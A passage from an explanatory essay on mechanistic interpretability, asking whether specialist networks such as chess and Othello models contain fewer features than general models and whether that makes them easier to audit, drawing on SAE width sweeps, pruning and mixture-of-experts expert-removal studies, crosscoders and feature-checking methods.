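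Specialist B needs fewer latents than the general model at the first two widths and more at the third. A researcher who had tried only 16,384 latents would have called B the simpler model. B might have many rare features that appear only in the widest dictionary, or that dictionary might be splitting B's common features more finely. Adding the widest dictionary's new latents to a smaller one, as Leask and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could also count only the latents that persist as the dictionary grows, since Peng and colleagues expect real features to persist.

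Which model needs fewer features can also depend on the standard of performance. Suppose a specialist model has 100 common features that share 96 percent of its activity equally, and 10,000 rare ones that share the other 4 percent equally. A general model has 2,000 features, all equally active. Covering 95 percent of each model's activity takes 99 features in the specialist and 1,900 in the general model, but covering 99 percent takes 7,600 and 1,980. If strong play depends on thousands of exceptions, a chess network could look simple until the standard is strict enough to include them.

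Comparing networks of the same size is also difficult because both may be full, and a full network tends to leave out the rarest features. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), a simple linear network with room for N features learned almost exactly the N most common of 32 tasks.

If chess has more useful features than a network can hold, a chess network and a general model of the same size could have the same number of features. The chess network would represent rarer tactics where the general model would represent other subjects. A narrow model might therefore have fewer features only when it is large relative to its domain, so researchers would need to vary network size as well as dictionary size.

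### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If a general model kept each skill in separate parts, researchers could remove the parts that one task doesn't need and count the features that remained. Michaud and colleagues tested whether this is possible.

In their earlier experiment, networks learned the parity of 16 digits only when they also trained on smaller parities. With that training, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers succeeded, compared with 19 of 40 with one layer of the same width. Making the single layer wide enough to match the two-layer network's parameter count didn't help (16 of 40). These results fit the idea that the first layer computes the small parities and the second combines them.

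In the pruning experiment, the researchers trained networks on two unrelated groups of parities, each with three small parities and one skill that combined them. They then removed the neurons that mattered least to one combined skill, stopping while 1,000 steps of training could still restore that skill. The pruned networks could often recover part of the other combined skill too, so some of the remaining neurons served both. The amount of overlap varied greatly with the random seed.

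Michaud and colleagues separated a skill they wanted from one they didn't by training a network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero. They could then remove more neurons, and the unwanted skill didn't return.

Narrow tasks can also fit into very small networks. Michaud and colleagues pruned a classifier of handwritten digits from 2,400 hidden neurons to fewer than 25 while keeping 97 percent accuracy on even digits.

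They found less separation in their language model experiment. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B and trained it further on Python code. In one run they removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions that carry information between layers, and the model recovered its original loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps. A model with randomly chosen parts removed started out worse but reached a loss of 1.301 at the same step. The knowledge needed for Python therefore didn't seem to be confined to particular neurons.

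Michaud and colleagues accept that a better pruning method might separate skills more cleanly. They also didn't test what else the pruned language models could do. The experiments don't give a feature count, because a feature can be spread over many neurons, so removing half of the neurons doesn't necessarily remove half of the features.

Newer models have larger parts that are easier to separate. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word or part of a word. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, removed 128 of the 256 experts in every layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, keeping those that contributed most on text that was mostly code. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2.1 percent on code and 131 percent on general chat. The model still solved about 89 percent of the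 problems in one coding test, whereas removing experts at random ruined the model.

This is better separation than Michaud and colleagues found, but the skills still shared many parts. Jha also tried keeping the experts that mattered much more for code than for general text. The results got worse the more strongly the selection favored code-specific experts, so coding seems to rely on experts that other tasks use too. The random pruning results don't necessarily conflict with this, because Llama was trained further after pruning and Jha's model wasn't.

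Jha's results also show why a comparison needs more than one measure of performance. The model's score on another coding test fell from 77.2 to 72.8 percent when it had half its experts. With a quarter of its experts, it predicted code better than with three eighths (a perplexity of 5.45 versus 5.89) but solved fewer problems in the first test (78.7 versus 86.0 percent). A dictionary that preserved a model's predictions could likewise make it worse at solving problems.

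### The closest existing comparison

No published study appears to have counted features in a specialist and a general model under matched conditions. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) came closest in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, but they compared narrow and general SAEs for the same general model. They trained SAEs on two Gemma 2 models with 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with Google's SAEs of the same widths, trained on broad text. The medical SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20 percent more of the variation in activations.

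This supports a limited version of the few-features view. For the same accuracy on medical text, a dictionary trained on medicine would probably need fewer latents than one that also covers everything else. But both dictionaries describe a model trained on far more than medicine, so the result doesn't show what a model trained only on medicine would contain. The medical SAEs may also have gained from learning the format of exam questions.

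O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a medical SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature the domain requires, but their experiments can't establish how many features that is. They varied the width from 16,384 to about a million latents and also raised the target for active latents from 20 to about 650, so any gain from a wider SAE could have come partly from using more latents at once.

Another approach is to train a crosscoder, which is one dictionary trained on two models together. Each latent has a direction in both models. If one direction is close to zero, the feature seems to belong only to the other model. Researchers could give a chess network and a language model the same games and count the features that only one of them has.

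These counts also depend on settings. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, and tests a version that reserves a tenth of the dictionary for them. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that separating the features of a mixture-of-experts model from those of an ordinary one required a stronger setting than earlier comparisons used. Even then, the latents didn't divide clearly into shared and exclusive features.

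Researchers could start with Othello, which takes little compute. They could train networks of the same size on either one game or several variants, then sweep the dictionary width for each. Positions from the ordinary game would give both kinds of network the same inputs. The variants share most of their board features, so the test would show whether the additional rules add many features.

### From counting features to auditing a model

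Even if narrow models have fewer features, they may not be easier to audit, because someone checking why a system made a decision needs only the features that affected that decision. Lin and colleagues compared BT4's moves using the 100 latents that most influenced each move, out of nearly half a million in the model's dictionaries.

The number of parts in an explanation also depends on whether the parts are latents or neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looked for the parts of a small Gemma model that account for particular tasks. At one setting, a task needed an average of 226 latents or 2,242 neurons. The two sets were about equally necessary and specific to their tasks. Using latents would leave an auditor with a tenth as many parts to examine, but the explanation might not be any easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) treats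 the number of parts only as a proxy for interpretability, and checks by hand whether people can follow the algorithm.

A network trained on fewer tasks can even be harder to explain. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained tiny networks to compute between one and six logic gates and counted the explanations that fit each network. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four. A network trained on one simple task may have so much spare capacity that several explanations fit it equally well. It isn't clear whether this applies to larger networks.

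An auditor also needs feature descriptions that can be checked. Lin and colleagues found that language models couldn't reliably describe BT4's latents, even though chess positions are highly structured. In Zhang's Othello network, latents that simple rules explain almost perfectly were rarer in later layers. So a network with few features could be harder to audit than one with many if most of those few have no clear description.

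One BT4 latent marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. Its precision is 99.3 percent, so an auditor can trust it when it is active, but its recall is only 23.8 percent, so a square may still be defended when the latent is off.

Yet this latent can change a decision. In the position where BT4 missed a mate in one, the latent was correctly inactive on h7, where White's queen would give mate. When Lin and colleagues copied its activity from a neighbouring square to h7, as if Black's rook defended that square, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 percent.

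### Rare exceptions

A short explanation of a model may leave out the cases an auditor cares about most. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that compressing a model into something a person can understand loses its edge cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule works, and risks often arise in those situations. The essay adds that if a paragraph could explain a model with terabytes of weights, the model could probably have been much smaller.

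That last point is weaker than it looks, because a trained network can be far more complicated than its task requires. Nim has a one-line solution, and some modular addition networks use every available frequency when a few would be enough. The point about exceptions is stronger, especially for chess. An explanation that accounts for BT4's choices in 99 percent of positions could miss most of what makes it a strong player.

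In a game, though, researchers can look for the exceptions systematically. A program can determine whether a piece is pinned or a move gives mate in any position, so it can test a latent's description on millions of positions and record every failure. If a description fails in one position out of 20,000, checking 1,000 random positions gives about a 5 percent chance of finding a failure. Checking about 60,000 raises the chance to 95 percent, and a program can do that easily.

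A program can rarely check the features of a language model. To test whether a latent tracks sarcasm, a person or another model has to judge each example. If the judge is wrong once in 100 examples, its mistakes will obscure a failure that occurs once in 20,000. A chess network with 5,000 features that a program can check might therefore be easier to audit than a language model with 500 that need human judgement.

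In chess, no program can check whether a king is "weak", because the word has no exact definition, and the best move is known for certain only in some positions, such as endings with seven or fewer pieces. Researchers also can't tell from the board whether the network uses a feature, so they still have to change the network's activations and see whether its move changes. Testing the network on random positions may not be enough either, since an opponent who finds a rare weakness can steer the game towards it.
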